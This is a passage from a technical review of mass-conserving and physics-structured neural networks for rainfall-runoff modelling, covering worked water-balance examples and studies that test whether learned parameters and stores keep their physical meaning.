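Under strict conservation, the only water that enters the network is the measured precipitation. Suppose a mountain river carries 1,050 mm in a typical year, but the gauges record only 1,000 mm of precipitation because wind blows snow past them. The network can remove water through its trash cell but cannot add any, so once the initial storage runs out, the predicted flow must fall short by at least 50 mm a year.

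*A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* (2025) adds a component through which water can enter or leave the network. On 531 US catchments, the relaxed network was more accurate than one that strictly conserves mass, but less accurate than an ordinary LSTM. Relaxing the constraint improved accuracy most on the Plains, where the network simulated water losses better, and in the West, where the results suggested sources of water other than the recorded precipitation.

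The paper proposes using such gains to find regions where strict conservation is unrealistic, which seems reasonable as a first check. But the extra water could come from, for example, groundwater from a neighbouring catchment, melting glaciers or unrecorded snowfall, and flow data alone can't distinguish them. In a cell without a snow store, the component might also improve the fit by removing water in winter and returning it in spring, even if no water crosses the catchment boundary.

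### One store with a readable outflow curve

The mass-conserving perceptron of Wang and Gupta goes further by fixing what each store is for. It starts from the water balance of one store:

X(t+1) = X(t) + U(t) − O(t) − L(t)

X is the water in the store, U the rain, O the flow to the river and L the loss, mainly to evaporation. Any rule that gives the outflow as a function of the content, O = f(X), can be rewritten as a gate f(X)/X multiplied by X. If O = X²/1000, for example, the gate is X/1000. A store of 100 mm then releases a tenth of its water, and a store of 200 mm releases a fifth. With the loss written in the same way, the balance becomes

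X(t+1) = (1 − G_O(t) − G_L(t)) X(t) + U(t)

The bracket plays the part of an LSTM's forget gate. Here, though, it is simply what remains after the outflow and the loss, and training cannot set it separately. In the basic version, the two gates are

G_O(t) = κ_O σ(a_O X̃(t) + b_O)

G_L(t) = κ_L σ(a_L D̃(t) + b_L)

D is the potential evaporation, and a tilde marks a quantity that the program rescales before using it in a gate. The constants κ_O and κ_L are the largest fractions that the store can release or lose in a day. The program computes them from three trained numbers, with κ_O = e^(c_O) / (e^(c_O) + e^(c_L) + e^(c_R)) and a matching formula for κ_L. Their sum is therefore always below 1, so the store can never release more than it holds. Adding the same amount to all three trained numbers leaves the κ values unchanged, so only the κ values are worth interpreting.

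Wang and Gupta tested the cell on 40 years of data from the Leaf River in Mississippi. The median yearly Kling–Gupta skill score was 0.64 with constant gates. It rose to 0.78 when the outflow gate could depend on the store's content, and to 0.85 when the loss gate could also depend on potential evaporation. The version that scored 0.85 needed seven trained parameters. Single-store cells of this kind compared favourably with small LSTMs on the same river.

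A hydrologist can judge the resulting curve. In a version that also kept the loss below potential evaporation, the outflow gate was near zero when the store held less than about 590 mm and levelled off at 0.048 above about 800 mm. Read literally, the curve means that the catchment produces no flow until it holds 590 mm, and that when very wet it releases 4.8% of its water per day, or a k of about 21 days. Wang and Gupta consider that rate reasonable for common soils. They also note that a_O and b_O only control the curve's position and steepness, so the curve is more informative than the parameters.

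The store mostly held between 640 and 770 mm. The two ends of the curve therefore lie largely outside the data, and their flat shape comes from the choice of a sigmoid. A more flexible curve for the outflow gate gave almost the same accuracy. The data support a steep rise between 640 and 770 mm much better than an exact threshold at 590 mm.

A physically correct constraint can also reduce accuracy. Evaporation cannot exceed potential evaporation, but enforcing this limit on losses lowered the median score from 0.85 to 0.84 and the worst year's score from 0.44 to 0.30. A more flexible loss gate raised the worst year's score to 0.54 with the limit still in place, which suggests that the original gate had the wrong shape and had been exceeding the limit to compensate.

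Wang and Gupta also added a relaxation gate to this cell. Its flow is G_M |X − c_M|, where c_M is the level at which no water is exchanged with the surroundings. After training, c_M was about 783 mm, with water entering below that level and leaving above it. The score for 1952, a very dry year, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The store stayed below 783 mm throughout that year, so the gate only added water. Wang and Gupta take this as support for an underground exchange. The parameter makes that claim specific enough to check against groundwater levels, which the weights of an LSTM could not do.

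Designers can connect several of these stores, as Wang and Gupta (2024) do in *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron*. Whether the model conserves water then also depends on the connections. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations* (2024) compares three rules for the weights that pass water from one layer of stores to the next. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, a flow of 10 mm might divide into 6 and 4 mm. If the weights only have to be positive, it might become 8 and 5 mm, which creates 3 mm of water. If the weights can take any sign, as in an ordinary neural network, a store can receive a negative flow.

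### Adding soil processes one at a time

*Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling*, published in March 2026, tests how much more structure a single store should have. Its five versions each add a process to the one before:

| Version | Added process | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited soil storage | Outflow is a constant fraction of the water above a minimum, and any water above a maximum runs off |
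| 2 | Wetness-dependent outflow | A learned gate lets wetter soil release a larger fraction |
| 3 | Porosity | Only the pores hold water, so the maximum is soil thickness × porosity |
| 4 | Limited infiltration | A learned gate sets how much rain enters the soil, and the rest runs off |
| 5 | Curved water table | Water-table height is soil thickness × (relative wetness)^b, with b above 1 |

The researchers trained each version separately on 15 US catchments in arid, snowy and rainy regions. The median skill score rose from 0.62 for version 1 to 0.77 for version 5. In most catchments, the biggest improvement came with version 2, which made outflow depend on storage, a change the Leaf River experiment had also supported. An LSTM trained separately on each catchment, with the same rain and potential evaporation data, scored 0.80.

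The paper also reports a median of 0.81 for the structured cells, slightly above the LSTM, and higher scores than the LSTM in 7 of the 15 catchments. For those figures, the researchers chose whichever of 20 configurations scored best in each catchment's test period. This unfairly favors the structured cells, because some configurations will do well in the test period by chance. The fairer comparison is 0.77 for the structured cells against 0.80 for the LSTM. The LSTM was also more dependable. In one snowy catchment it scored 0.69, while the best of the 20 configurations scored only 0.29, probably because none had a snow store.

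The 20 configurations came from running each version with and without surface ponding and with and without drainage to deep ground. Ponding changed the scores by about 0.01 or less. Drainage raised them by 0.38 on average in snowy catchments and by 0.16 in arid ones, but lowered them by 0.05 to 0.08 in rainy ones. The researchers conclude that drainage in rainy catchments removed stored water needed to sustain the river.

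Training could have closed the drainage gate, because a large enough negative bias brings the gate close to zero and makes the cell behave as if it had no drainage. A cell with the gate can therefore fit the training years at least as well as one without it. If it does worse on the test years, either the gate fitted peculiarities of the training years or the optimiser failed to find the better setting. The lower score is evidence against including the gate in such a cell, but only weak evidence that no water drains to deep ground.

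The gain in snowy catchments is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that drainage represents the delayed release of meltwater. In their equations, however, drained water leaves the cell and never reaches the river, so drainage cannot represent a delay. It may instead be removing water that the cell would otherwise release in the wrong season. If so, the fitted drainage rate would partly reflect the cell's lack of a snow store.

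### A known equation with parameters from a network

Another option is to fix the whole equation and let a neural network supply its parameters. For the draining store, this gives

S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − S(t)/k

k = g(A)

where A stands for the catchment's fixed attributes and g is the network, as in Xia's river model. The network can estimate k even where no river gauge exists. A reader can see the value of k but not the reasons for it, which remain inside g.

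The weakness of a cell built for known dynamics is its fixed equation. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling* notes that embedding a conventional river model in a neural network has brought accuracy close to an LSTM's, but that a single fixed structure may not help in regions where other processes dominate.

Some designs, including differentiable versions of the HBV river model, therefore let the network set certain parameters each day, so that k = g(A, weather up to day t). This makes the cell much more flexible. Suppose the store holds 100 mm and the day's measured outflow is 12.5 mm. Setting k to 100/12.5 = 8 days reproduces that flow. The store now holds 87.5 mm, and if the next day's outflow is 5 mm, a k of 17.5 days reproduces that too. As long as the store doesn't run out of water, some series of daily k values will fit any record of outflow.

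The equation then guarantees only that the water balances. 1/k(t) is an output gate, and the design has become a mass-conserving network with one cell. Real networks are less flexible, since they have to compute k from the weather without access to the flow. But a daily k that fits better may do so partly by compensating for errors in the equation. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* criticizes time-varying parameters for this reason and lets its outflow fraction depend only on how wet the soil is. A designer can limit the problem by giving g only inputs that have a physical reason to affect k. For instance, if frozen ground drains more slowly, k could depend on soil temperature alone, and a reader could plot the relationship.

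### A known equation plus a learned correction

A designer who trusts the equation but expects it to be incomplete can add a neural network to it. The network's output can enter through the input, the update rule or the prediction.

On the Leaf River, Wang and Gupta let their cell learn to correct its rain input before it reached the store. The cell learned to add water on days with more than about 130 mm of recorded rain, which might mean that rain gauges miss some of the rain in extreme storms. The correction improved the results only slightly. When Hoedt and colleagues tried rescaling the rain in their network, the results got worse.

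A correction to the update rule is more powerful and harder to interpret. For the draining store, it could take the form

Q(t) = S(t)/k + r(S(t), T(t))

S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − Q(t)

where Q is the outflow, T the temperature and r the learned correction. Water still balances, because the same Q leaves the store and enters the river. The difficulty is that r can do the work of the known term. Suppose the true k is 10 days, so that a store of 100 mm releases 10 mm. A cell with k = 20 days releases 5 mm through the known term, and if the network has learned r = S/20, it supplies the other 5 mm. The two settings give identical flows on every day, and no amount of flow data can decide between them. This is compensation in its simplest form. Researchers can look for it by deliberately damaging the known equation and checking whether accuracy falls.

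The designer can reduce the overlap in several ways. One is to penalise large corrections during training, so that r fits only what the known term can't explain. In the example, the penalty would favour k = 10 days and r = 0. Another is to leave S out of the correction's inputs, which would prevent the correction from copying S/k directly. A third is to hold the known constants fixed, as Nascimento and Viana did in their crack model. Oddo's PhyGRU has a similar overlap between its spring equation and its learned gate.

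Correcting only the prediction leaves the equation's states unchanged. *Machine learning assisted hybrid models can improve streamflow simulation in diverse catchments* does this by feeding the output of conventional river models into an LSTM. The conventional model's stores keep their meaning because the LSTM doesn't affect them. But if the store releases 10 mm and the LSTM raises the prediction to 12.5 mm, the extra 2.5 mm doesn't come from any store. A reader can still trust the conventional model's water balance, but it doesn't explain the LSTM's better prediction.

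### Cells that are easy to analyse

Sometimes nobody knows the equation, and the designer can only choose a form that will be easy to study afterwards. A piecewise-linear cell follows one linear rule in each region of its state space. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, describe one such cell:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W Φ(z(t)) + h

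The matrix A is diagonal, W is a full matrix, and h is a vector of constants. The function Φ leaves most entries of the state unchanged and replaces negative values with zero in the other P entries. Each of those P entries can be positive or negative, so there are at most 2^P regions.

A draining store with a second outlet at 100 mm is a cell of this kind. Suppose it releases 10% of its content every day, plus 20% of anything above 100 mm:

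S(t+1) = 0.9 S(t) − 0.2 max(0, S(t) − 100) + P(t)

Below 100 mm, the store follows the old rule. Above 100 mm, the rule becomes S(t+1) = 0.7 S(t) + 20 + P(t), and with 20 mm of rain a day the store settles at 133 mm. A small disturbance shrinks by 10% a day below 100 mm and by 30% a day above it. Simple algebra gives all of these figures, whereas for an LSTM, Sussillo and Barak's method must search for fixed points numerically and might miss some.

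The analysis stays easy only if there are few regions. Two entries with a threshold give at most 4 regions, but ten give up to 1,024. The algebra also shows only how fast a state decays, not what it represents. In the example, we know that S is soil water only because the equation was written that way from the start.

Hemmer and colleagues arrived at a much smaller model by simplifying DynaMix, a network of about 10,000 parameters that blends several piecewise-linear cells. DynaMix learned from about 600,000 trajectories of 34 systems. Given a short recording of an unfamiliar system, called the context, it predicts how that system will continue without further training. The researchers removed or simplified one component after another and ended with a rule they call DynaBase:

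z(t+1) = α z(t) + β c(τ) + (1 − α − β) c(τ+1)

Here c(τ) is the point in the recording closest to the current state, and c(τ+1) is the point that followed it. The only parameters are α and β. If the rule must also reproduce the recording exactly whenever it starts from a recorded point, β has to equal −α, which leaves

z(t+1) = c(τ+1) + α (z(t) − c(τ))

The rule takes the value that followed the most similar past state and adds α times the difference between the current state and that past state. Suppose the recording went from 4.0 to 5.0 and the current state is 4.2. The prediction is 5.0 with α = 0, 5.1 with α = 0.5, and 5.24 with α = 1.2.

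So α is easy to interpret as the factor by which a departure from the recording grows or shrinks in one step. Hemmer and colleagues prove that with α = 0 the model ends up repeating part of the recording forever. When α is between 0 and 1, the distance to the recording never increases. When α is above 1, small differences grow, and predictions usually diverge to infinity, but for some recordings they stay bounded and become chaotic. They report that the rule is highly competitive with far larger models on both cyclic and chaotic systems.

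The value of α also depends on the training objective. Minimising the one-step-ahead error often led to simple copying, while training for the right long-term distribution of states could recover chaotic behaviour. So even if a parameter is easy to understand, its value can reflect the training objective as much as the system.

DynaBase would not suit a river as it stands, because its rule has no term for rain. A deeper obstacle is that the rule works the same way after any rotation of the axes. Hemmer and colleagues show that requiring this leaves only this two-parameter family. The requirement makes sense for the geometry of an unknown system, but rotating the axes of a catchment model would mix snow with groundwater. A rule that works the same way after such mixing cannot treat either as a separate store.

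### A penalty in the training loss

It is also possible to leave the LSTM's structure alone and add a physical law to the training error. For the water balance, the loss would be

(predicted flow − measured flow)² + λ (rain − predicted flow − evaporation − change in storage)²

averaged over all days. The constant λ sets how much the balance matters. The network would need extra outputs for evaporation and storage, unless measurements were available.

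This approach is easy to apply to any network, but it compromises between matching the gauge and satisfying the balance. Suppose the gauge records 12 mm on a day when the balance allows only 10 mm. The loss is smallest when the predicted flow is (12 + 10λ)/(1 + λ), which is 11 mm for λ = 1 and 10.2 mm for λ = 9. No finite λ brings it down to exactly 10 mm. The designs above that build in conservation would satisfy the balance exactly, but with a larger error against the gauge.

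The penalty also acts only during training, so nothing checks the balance when the network predicts a new day. The balance may hold well for weather like that in the training record and fail in a storm larger than any in it. In the mass-conserving LSTM, the balance holds for every storm because it follows from the update equations. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* raises the further objection that states learned under a penalty need not correspond to physical quantities.

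Hoedt and colleagues gave their conserving network a second output for unobserved losses and penalised any difference between the water leaving the cells and the sum of the two outputs. The second output followed the yearly cycle expected of evaporation, but adding it did not significantly improve the flow predictions, so they kept the trash cell. Someone more interested in evaporation than in small gains in accuracy might have chosen the second output.

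A network may also conserve water fairly well with neither a penalty nor a built-in constraint. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) trained an LSTM to route runoff through river networks. Over nine years, the gap between each basin's runoff and the LSTM's predicted outflow was comparable to the gap in gauge records and in a physical model. The gauge records don't balance exactly either, because rivers lose water to evaporation, the ground and human use. When measurements don't balance, a penalty with a moderate λ can be more sensible than an exact constraint, which would force the error into a store or a parameter.

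## Testing whether the parameters and states mean what their names say

A structured cell can still predict flow well when its rain data or its equation contains errors, because its fitted parameters can compensate for them. A good score for flow therefore doesn't establish that k is a drainage time or that S is an amount of soil water. The data may also be insufficient to determine a parameter's value.

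A parameter is identifiable if no other value fits the data equally well. Suppose 5 mm of rain falls every day on a draining store whose outflow has become steady. The outflow is 5 mm a day whether k is 10 days or 100, so measurements from this period can't determine k. A dry week would be enough, because the outflow would then fall by 10% a day if k is 10 days and by 1% a day if k is 100. But in Nascimento and Viana's crack model, C and F appear only as a product, so no amount of crack-length data can separate them.

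Compensation occurs when the flexible part of a hybrid model makes up for errors in the fixed part, so that the errors don't show in the fit. A single fitted constant can do something similar. Fitting the daily Euler store gave a k of 2.055 days when the true k was 1.5 days, and it would give the same value from any starting point. Training a model several times can therefore reveal a parameter that the data do not determine, but not one that is consistently wrong. To find a consistently wrong parameter, a modeller needs a known answer, an independent measurement or a deliberate change to the equation.

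### Recovering known values from simulated data

The most direct test is to generate data from an equation with known constants, train the cell on that data and check whether it recovers the constants. Oddo did this with PhyGRU, a GRU in which one Euler step of the spring equation replaces the learned candidate. The state holds a position, a velocity and, optionally, up to three latent states, which are extra numbers with no physical meaning whose rates of change are learned. Oddo removed the reset gate, because resetting a position or velocity would make the spring's motion discontinuous, but kept the update gate z. Here z is the weight on the new candidate, the reverse of Cho and colleagues' convention.

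The simulated spring had mass a = 1, damping b = 0.5 and stiffness c = 0.2. Oddo generated one 60-second run for training, another for choosing the best version of each network, and a third for testing.

| Model | Trained parameters | Test error | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True spring | – | – | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Starting guess | – | – | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| PhyGRU, no latent state | 11 | 0.170 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
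| PhyGRU, one latent state | 23 | 0.255 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| PhyGRU, two latent states | 39 | 0.044 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| PhyGRU, three latent states | 59 | 0.243 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GRU with 32 units | 3,393 | 0.351 | – | – | – |

The best PhyGRU had an eighth of the GRU's error and about 1% as many parameters. But training moved b and c away from their true values in all four versions, even though the cell contained the equation that had produced the data.

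The reason follows from the update rule. Let f be the rate of change given by the spring equation, so that the candidate is h(t−1) + Δt f. The new state is then

h(t) = (1 − z) h(t−1) + z [h(t−1) + Δt f] = h(t−1) + z Δt f

The gate z multiplies f, which divides the force by the mass a, so the velocity update depends on z and a only through their ratio. A mass of 0.5 with a gate of 0.5 therefore gives the same update as a mass of 1 with a gate of 1. Even with the true constants, the cell would be slightly too slow, because a sigmoid gate never quite reaches 1.

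Position and velocity have separate gates, z_x and z_v. If both are constant, the position moves as it would for a spring with

damping ÷ mass = z_v b/a

stiffness ÷ mass = z_x z_v c/a

The true ratios are 0.5 and 0.2. The constants learned without a latent state give 1.45 and 1.31 when both gates are 1, but gates of z_x = 0.44 and z_v = 0.345 bring these to 0.5 and 0.2. Many other combinations of a, b and the gates would give the same ratios, so a and b aren't identifiable. The trained gates also change with the position, velocity and load, so they can compensate for wrong constants in more ways. Oddo concludes that the gate made the dominant contribution even in this simple case.

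The data should determine the stiffness c, though, because no gate can change where the spring comes to rest. Under a steady load u, the cell stops moving only when u = c x. The four learned values of c are close together, between 0.80 and 0.86, while a ranges from 0.38 to 0.66. These values of c may also be close to correct. Oddo divided the positions and loads by their largest training values, which multiplies the true a, b and c by a common factor. If the largest displacement was about four times the largest load, which is plausible because a slow load stretches the true spring by five times the load's size, the correct c in these units is about 0.8. The scaling doesn't change the ratios b/a and c/a, so it can't explain the errors in them.

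The accuracy figures need caution too. Oddo used one random seed, and the error shows no pattern as the number of latent states increases. When Oddo trained the version with one latent state in 32-bit arithmetic for another experiment, its error was 0.011 instead of 0.255. If rounding alone can make that much difference, the ranking of the four versions means little, although all four beat every GRU on this spring.

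The PhyGRU's advantage shrank or reversed when its equation was wrong. With an extra nonlinear term in the simulated system, the best PhyGRU had an error of 1.20, against 1.47 for the best GRU. On a system with one more state than the spring equation allows for, a four-unit GRU had an error of 0.099, against 0.120 for the PhyGRU. The GRU also had the lower error, 0.35 against 0.43, when the original spring's damping and stiffness drifted over time.

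Hybrid models can pass this test. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) simulated a store with an outflow of S^β/k and a factor α that scales evaporation. They calculated its flow from the real weather of five British catchments, with α = 0.8, β = 1.2 and k = 24. An LSTM then set the three parameters each day, so changes in their values could have hidden many kinds of error. The parameters stayed nearly constant at their true values, and the NSE averaged 1.0 over five random starts.

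They also tried incorrect equations. When the equation had a linear outflow and an overflow level, the LSTM raised k at low flow and lowered it at high flow. The predictions were still nearly perfect, so only the changes in k showed that the equation was wrong. When they instead added an unnecessary threshold to the correct equation, training set the threshold to zero and recovered the other three parameters.

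The result may be better partly because the LSTM can produce constant parameters by making them independent of the weather, whereas PhyGRU's gate approaches 1 only with ever larger weights. The simulated flows also contained no measurement noise. With real data, the parameters could vary even if the equation were correct.

### Damaging the equation on purpose

Nobody knows the true parameters of a real catchment, but a researcher can replace a sensible equation in the model with a bad one. If the sensible equation was responsible for the good predictions, accuracy should fall.

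Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tried this on 669 British catchments. Their sound model was a conventional river model with separate stores for soil water, fast flow, interflow (water moving sideways through the soil) and baseflow (the slow supply from the ground). An LSTM with 64 units set its parameters each day. They replaced the river model with a single bucket whose only parameters are a drainage time and an evaporation factor. They also built a nonsensical model in which rain enters the baseflow store first, passes through the interflow store and reaches the soil last.

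| Fixed part | Median NSE alone | Median NSE with the LSTM | Median correlation with soil moisture, with the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Nonsensical model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM only) | – | 0.87 | 0.90, using a probe |

Replacing the sound model with the nonsensical one lowers the NSE by 0.25 when the parameters are constant, but by only 0.04 when the LSTM sets them, so the network makes up for about five-sixths of the loss. The single bucket does better than the sound model, so anyone choosing among the three structures by their flow predictions would pick the bucket. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against choosing structures this way.

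Human interference was not the main reason for this result. The sound model doesn't represent dams or water abstraction, so the LSTM could have been correcting for their effects. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on 60 nearly natural catchments that were large enough for daily data. The scores were 0.87 with the sound model, 0.88 with the bucket and 0.82 with the nonsensical model.

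The soil store's equation shows one way an LSTM can disable part of a model. The water leaving the soil is

outflow = inflow × (content ÷ capacity)^β

Suppose the soil holds 80 mm, its capacity is 160 mm and β is 2. If 10 mm comes in, a quarter of it (2.5 mm) passes through. If the LSTM lowers the capacity to 80 mm for that day, all 10 mm passes through and the store has no effect.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues found this behaviour when they examined the nonsensical model in one catchment. The soil capacity closely followed the soil's content, so extra water went straight through. The average soil capacity was 83.5 mm, compared with 398.6 mm when the same model had constant parameters. The LSTM also adjusted the baseflow store's drainage time so that the store's content hardly changed. As a result, the three stores in a row worked roughly like a single store with a delay.

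In the same catchment, the LSTM also altered the sound model, leaving the model's baseflow store unused and sending most of the water through the fast-flow store. The predicted flows looked much like those of the sound model with constant parameters, so the change would not have been visible in a plot of river flow.

Parameters at the edge of their permitted range can be another warning. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that training pushed the drainage times of the nonsensical model's first two stores to their lower limits, which reduced the delay those stores caused. Wider limits might have raised the score further, but they would also have let the LSTM remove more of the structure under test.

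However, changing the parameters can't create water. The sound model with the LSTM scored below 0 in 44 catchments, while the LSTM alone did so in 3. Of those 44, 37 were also among the worst for the sound model with constant parameters, which suggests faults in the weather data. An LSTM can correct for missing rain because it doesn't have to conserve water. So the fixed equations do restrict the hybrid, largely through the water balance, which all three structures share.

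This experiment shows that the LSTM can override a bad structure, but not that it overrides a good one. Researchers would have to examine the stores themselves to find that out.

### Comparing a store with a quantity it was never trained on

The hybrid models were trained only on river flow, so they can be tested against data on other variables. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil stores with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, the same model-based estimates that Lees and colleagues used for their probe. The sound model's median correlation was 0.86, but the nonsensical model reached 0.85 and the single bucket, which has no separate soil store, reached 0.82. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the sound model's soil store holds soil water.

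All three models receive the same rain and potential evaporation, and soil moisture depends strongly on both, so almost any store that fills with rain and empties through evaporation will rise and fall with soil moisture. The useful figure is the improvement over a trivial baseline, which here is 0.01 over the nonsensical model. An even simpler baseline would be an untrained running total of rain minus evaporation that loses a fixed percentage each day.

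Correlation is also a lenient test because it does not compare amounts. A store that varies between 80 and 100 mm can correlate perfectly with soil moisture that varies between 200 and 400 mm. As with Lees and colleagues' probe, some of the correlation may come from a shared seasonal cycle. Subtracting each series' usual value for the time of year would show whether the store also follows unusually wet and dry periods. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues add that correlation should not be the only standard, because the LSTM may have changed the structure that gave the store its name.

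Comparing maps of stored water is a harder test than comparing catchment averages. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (November 2026) introduced PECAN, which divides a watershed into squares 4 km wide and gives each one a fast and a slow store. The researchers trained it on river flow at two gauges in a mountainous Colorado watershed. Averaged over the watershed, its stored water correlated with satellite-based soil moisture estimates at up to 0.8, but PECAN put the wettest areas in different places than those estimates did.

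Errors in the satellite product may explain part of the disagreement. Its grid is coarser, at about 9 km, and satellite readings add little to it when the ground is frozen or covered in snow. Maps from VIC, a conventional physical model of the watershed, also differed from the satellite maps and looked more like PECAN's. An independent reference is useful only if it is more reliable than the model under test, and few such references exist for water stored underground.

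### Following the water through the year

A seasonal check needs less precise data, because hydrologists know roughly when each process should happen. In the Colorado watershed, snow builds up until about April, the river peaks in May and June, and evaporation in the mountains is greatest in summer. A modeller can calculate the average monthly flow of water through each part of the cell and compare its timing with this pattern.

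PECAN fails this check. The loss term it inherits from the mass-conserving LSTM should consist largely of evaporation, but it begins to grow in November, peaks around February and nearly disappears in summer. Its monthly values correlate with precipitation at above 0.9, but only weakly or negatively with the evaporation simulated by VIC. The cell is discarding much of the winter snow that should feed the river in spring.

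Because of this error, the strictly conserving version predicts too little flow during the melt, especially in June. By then its loss term is close to zero and its output gate is wide open, so the flow is low because the cell has too little water left, not because it is holding water back.

The researchers also built a relaxed version that can exchange water with an outside source, which raises the NSE at the watershed's outlet from 0.76 to 0.81. The exchange removes water during the winter and adds water during the melt, mainly in May and June, so it is probably substituting for a snow store that the model lacks.

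The two versions differ in other ways, so the exchange may not account for the whole gain. Both start each prediction with empty stores, but the strict version uses the previous 60 days of weather and the relaxed version uses 180. When the strict version predicts the flow on 15 June, its input begins in mid-April, so January's snow can't contribute to that prediction. In midwinter, the cell produces the same river flow whether it keeps the snow or discards it, so training does little to favor keeping it.

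The relaxed version's window reaches back to mid-December, but its stores don't follow the snow clearly either, so the window isn't the only cause. The paper recommends adding an explicit snow component and carrying the stores over from one window to the next. It covers only one watershed, but it cites a large study of mass-conserving perceptrons that reported similar compensation for snow.

### Refitting and watching the parameters move

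Retraining a cell from several random starts shows whether its parameters are identifiable. If five runs predict a catchment's flow equally well but give k values of 8, 12, 15, 30 and 40 days, the flow data don't determine k, and none of these values should be used as a measurement. If all five runs give about 12 days, k is at least reproducible, though it may still be compensating for a process missing from the cell.

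When a network changes the parameters over time, how they vary within a single run is also evidence of whether they mean what their names say. If the equation were complete, parameters that describe properties of the ground would stay nearly constant, as they did in Álvarez Chaves and colleagues' simulated example. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues plotted the daily parameters of their sound model in two British catchments. In one, the drainage time of the baseflow store varied with the seasons and was longer in dry periods, which makes some physical sense because dry soil conducts water less easily.

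In the other catchment, most parameters changed rapidly, and the LSTM raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, about four times the gain in the first catchment. The researchers take the rapid changes as a sign that the LSTM was making up for processes missing from the equation. This explanation fits the design, since the LSTM can influence the prediction only through the parameters, but two catchments can't establish a general rule.

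Movement in the parameters may also mean that several parameter sets predict equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality. *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* (Poudel and Steinschneider, 2026) tested for it with 531 US catchments and HBV, a conventional river model with 20 parameters. An LSTM reads a one-year window of weather along with the catchment's fixed attributes, and produces one parameter set for the whole window. The parameters can change as the window moves forward.

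In most catchments the parameters hardly varied over time. The researchers divided each parameter's standard deviation over time by its mean and averaged the results across the parameters. This average never exceeded 0.2, equivalent to a standard deviation of 2 days for a k with a mean of 10 days. Where the parameters varied more, several followed a yearly cycle, including the soil's water capacity, which one would expect to stay much the same all year.

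Poudel and Steinschneider then tested whether letting the parameters change over time improved predictions. They ran the model on the test years with a new parameter set every 60 days, and again with one fixed set. Accuracy differed little overall, even in the 20 catchments where the parameters changed most. Among catchments left out of training, the fixed set did slightly better where the parameters changed most. Parameter changes that reflected real changes in the ground should have improved predictions, so the researchers suspect equifinality. They limit this conclusion to networks that produce one parameter set per window, and it may not apply to daily parameters like those in the British experiment.

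They also replaced the LSTM with an ordinary network that reads only the fixed attributes, so each catchment's parameters stay constant over time. With a single copy of HBV, this reduced the median NSE from 0.67 to 0.63. With 16 copies run in parallel and their flows averaged, both designs scored 0.71. Fixing the parameters therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but each catchment then has 16 values for its soil capacity, which are hardly easier to interpret than one value that varies over time.

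Constant parameters can also predict well without reflecting the attributes that supposedly determine them. When Poudel and Steinschneider shuffled the attributes, giving each catchment another's climate, soil and terrain, the 16-copy model with fixed parameters still scored 0.68 on the test years in the catchments it had trained on. The network could use the false attributes to identify each catchment. In catchments outside the training set, shuffling lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.47. But the model scored 0.62 there with only latitude and longitude in place of the attributes, so even a good score in new catchments doesn't show that the network has learned how an attribute such as clay content affects drainage.

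### How much the network still has to supply

None of these tests gives a single figure for how much the equation contributes to the prediction. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues propose one based on entropy, a measure of how widely a set of values is scattered. Each day, the LSTM's 64 outputs define a point in a 64-dimensional space, and the points spread out more when the outputs vary more from day to day. The researchers compare the entropy of the LSTM inside a hybrid model with that of an LSTM that predicts flow on its own. If the equation helps, the hybrid's LSTM should contribute less to the prediction and therefore have a lower entropy.

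This worked as expected on the simulated store, where the LSTM had ten units. The LSTM paired with the true equation had the lowest entropy, followed by the one whose equation had an unnecessary threshold. The LSTM had higher entropy when paired with either of two wrong structures than it had alone, although all the models predicted the flow almost perfectly.

Across 671 real British catchments, the LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91%, and the sound model had the lowest in only 8 catchments. The median entropy was −151 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms) for the LSTM alone, −128 for the nonsensical model, −113 for the sound model and −111 for the bucket. More negative values mean less variation, so by this measure, adding a river model usually made the LSTM's task harder.

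The nonsensical model's good result shows that the measure isn't enough by itself. Low entropy can mean that an equation is right or that the LSTM can easily bypass it. The researchers recommend plotting the parameters and stores to tell these apart. They also let only one parameter of the sound model vary, the exponent β in its soil store. Entropy rose well above that of the fully flexible version, while accuracy was only slightly better than with constant parameters. Varying one parameter at a time could help locate the faulty part of an equation.

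Entropy also depends on the scale of the outputs. If all 64 outputs were 10% smaller and the weights that read them were larger to compensate, the predictions would be the same, but the entropy would be 6.7 nats lower. An LSTM that supplies parameters may need larger outputs than one that predicts flow directly, so part of the entropy gap between them may come from output scale rather than the quality of the equation.

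### What a sound structure can preserve

The case for structured hybrids is stronger than the nonsensical model suggests, because nobody would use that model in practice. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil store in their sound model when the LSTM varied the parameters daily with the same store when the parameters were constant, and found a median correlation of 0.96. The LSTM could have changed how the store worked, as it did in the nonsensical model, but the store mostly rose and fell as it did with constant parameters. The researchers conclude that daily parameters "partially" compromise the model's physical meaning.

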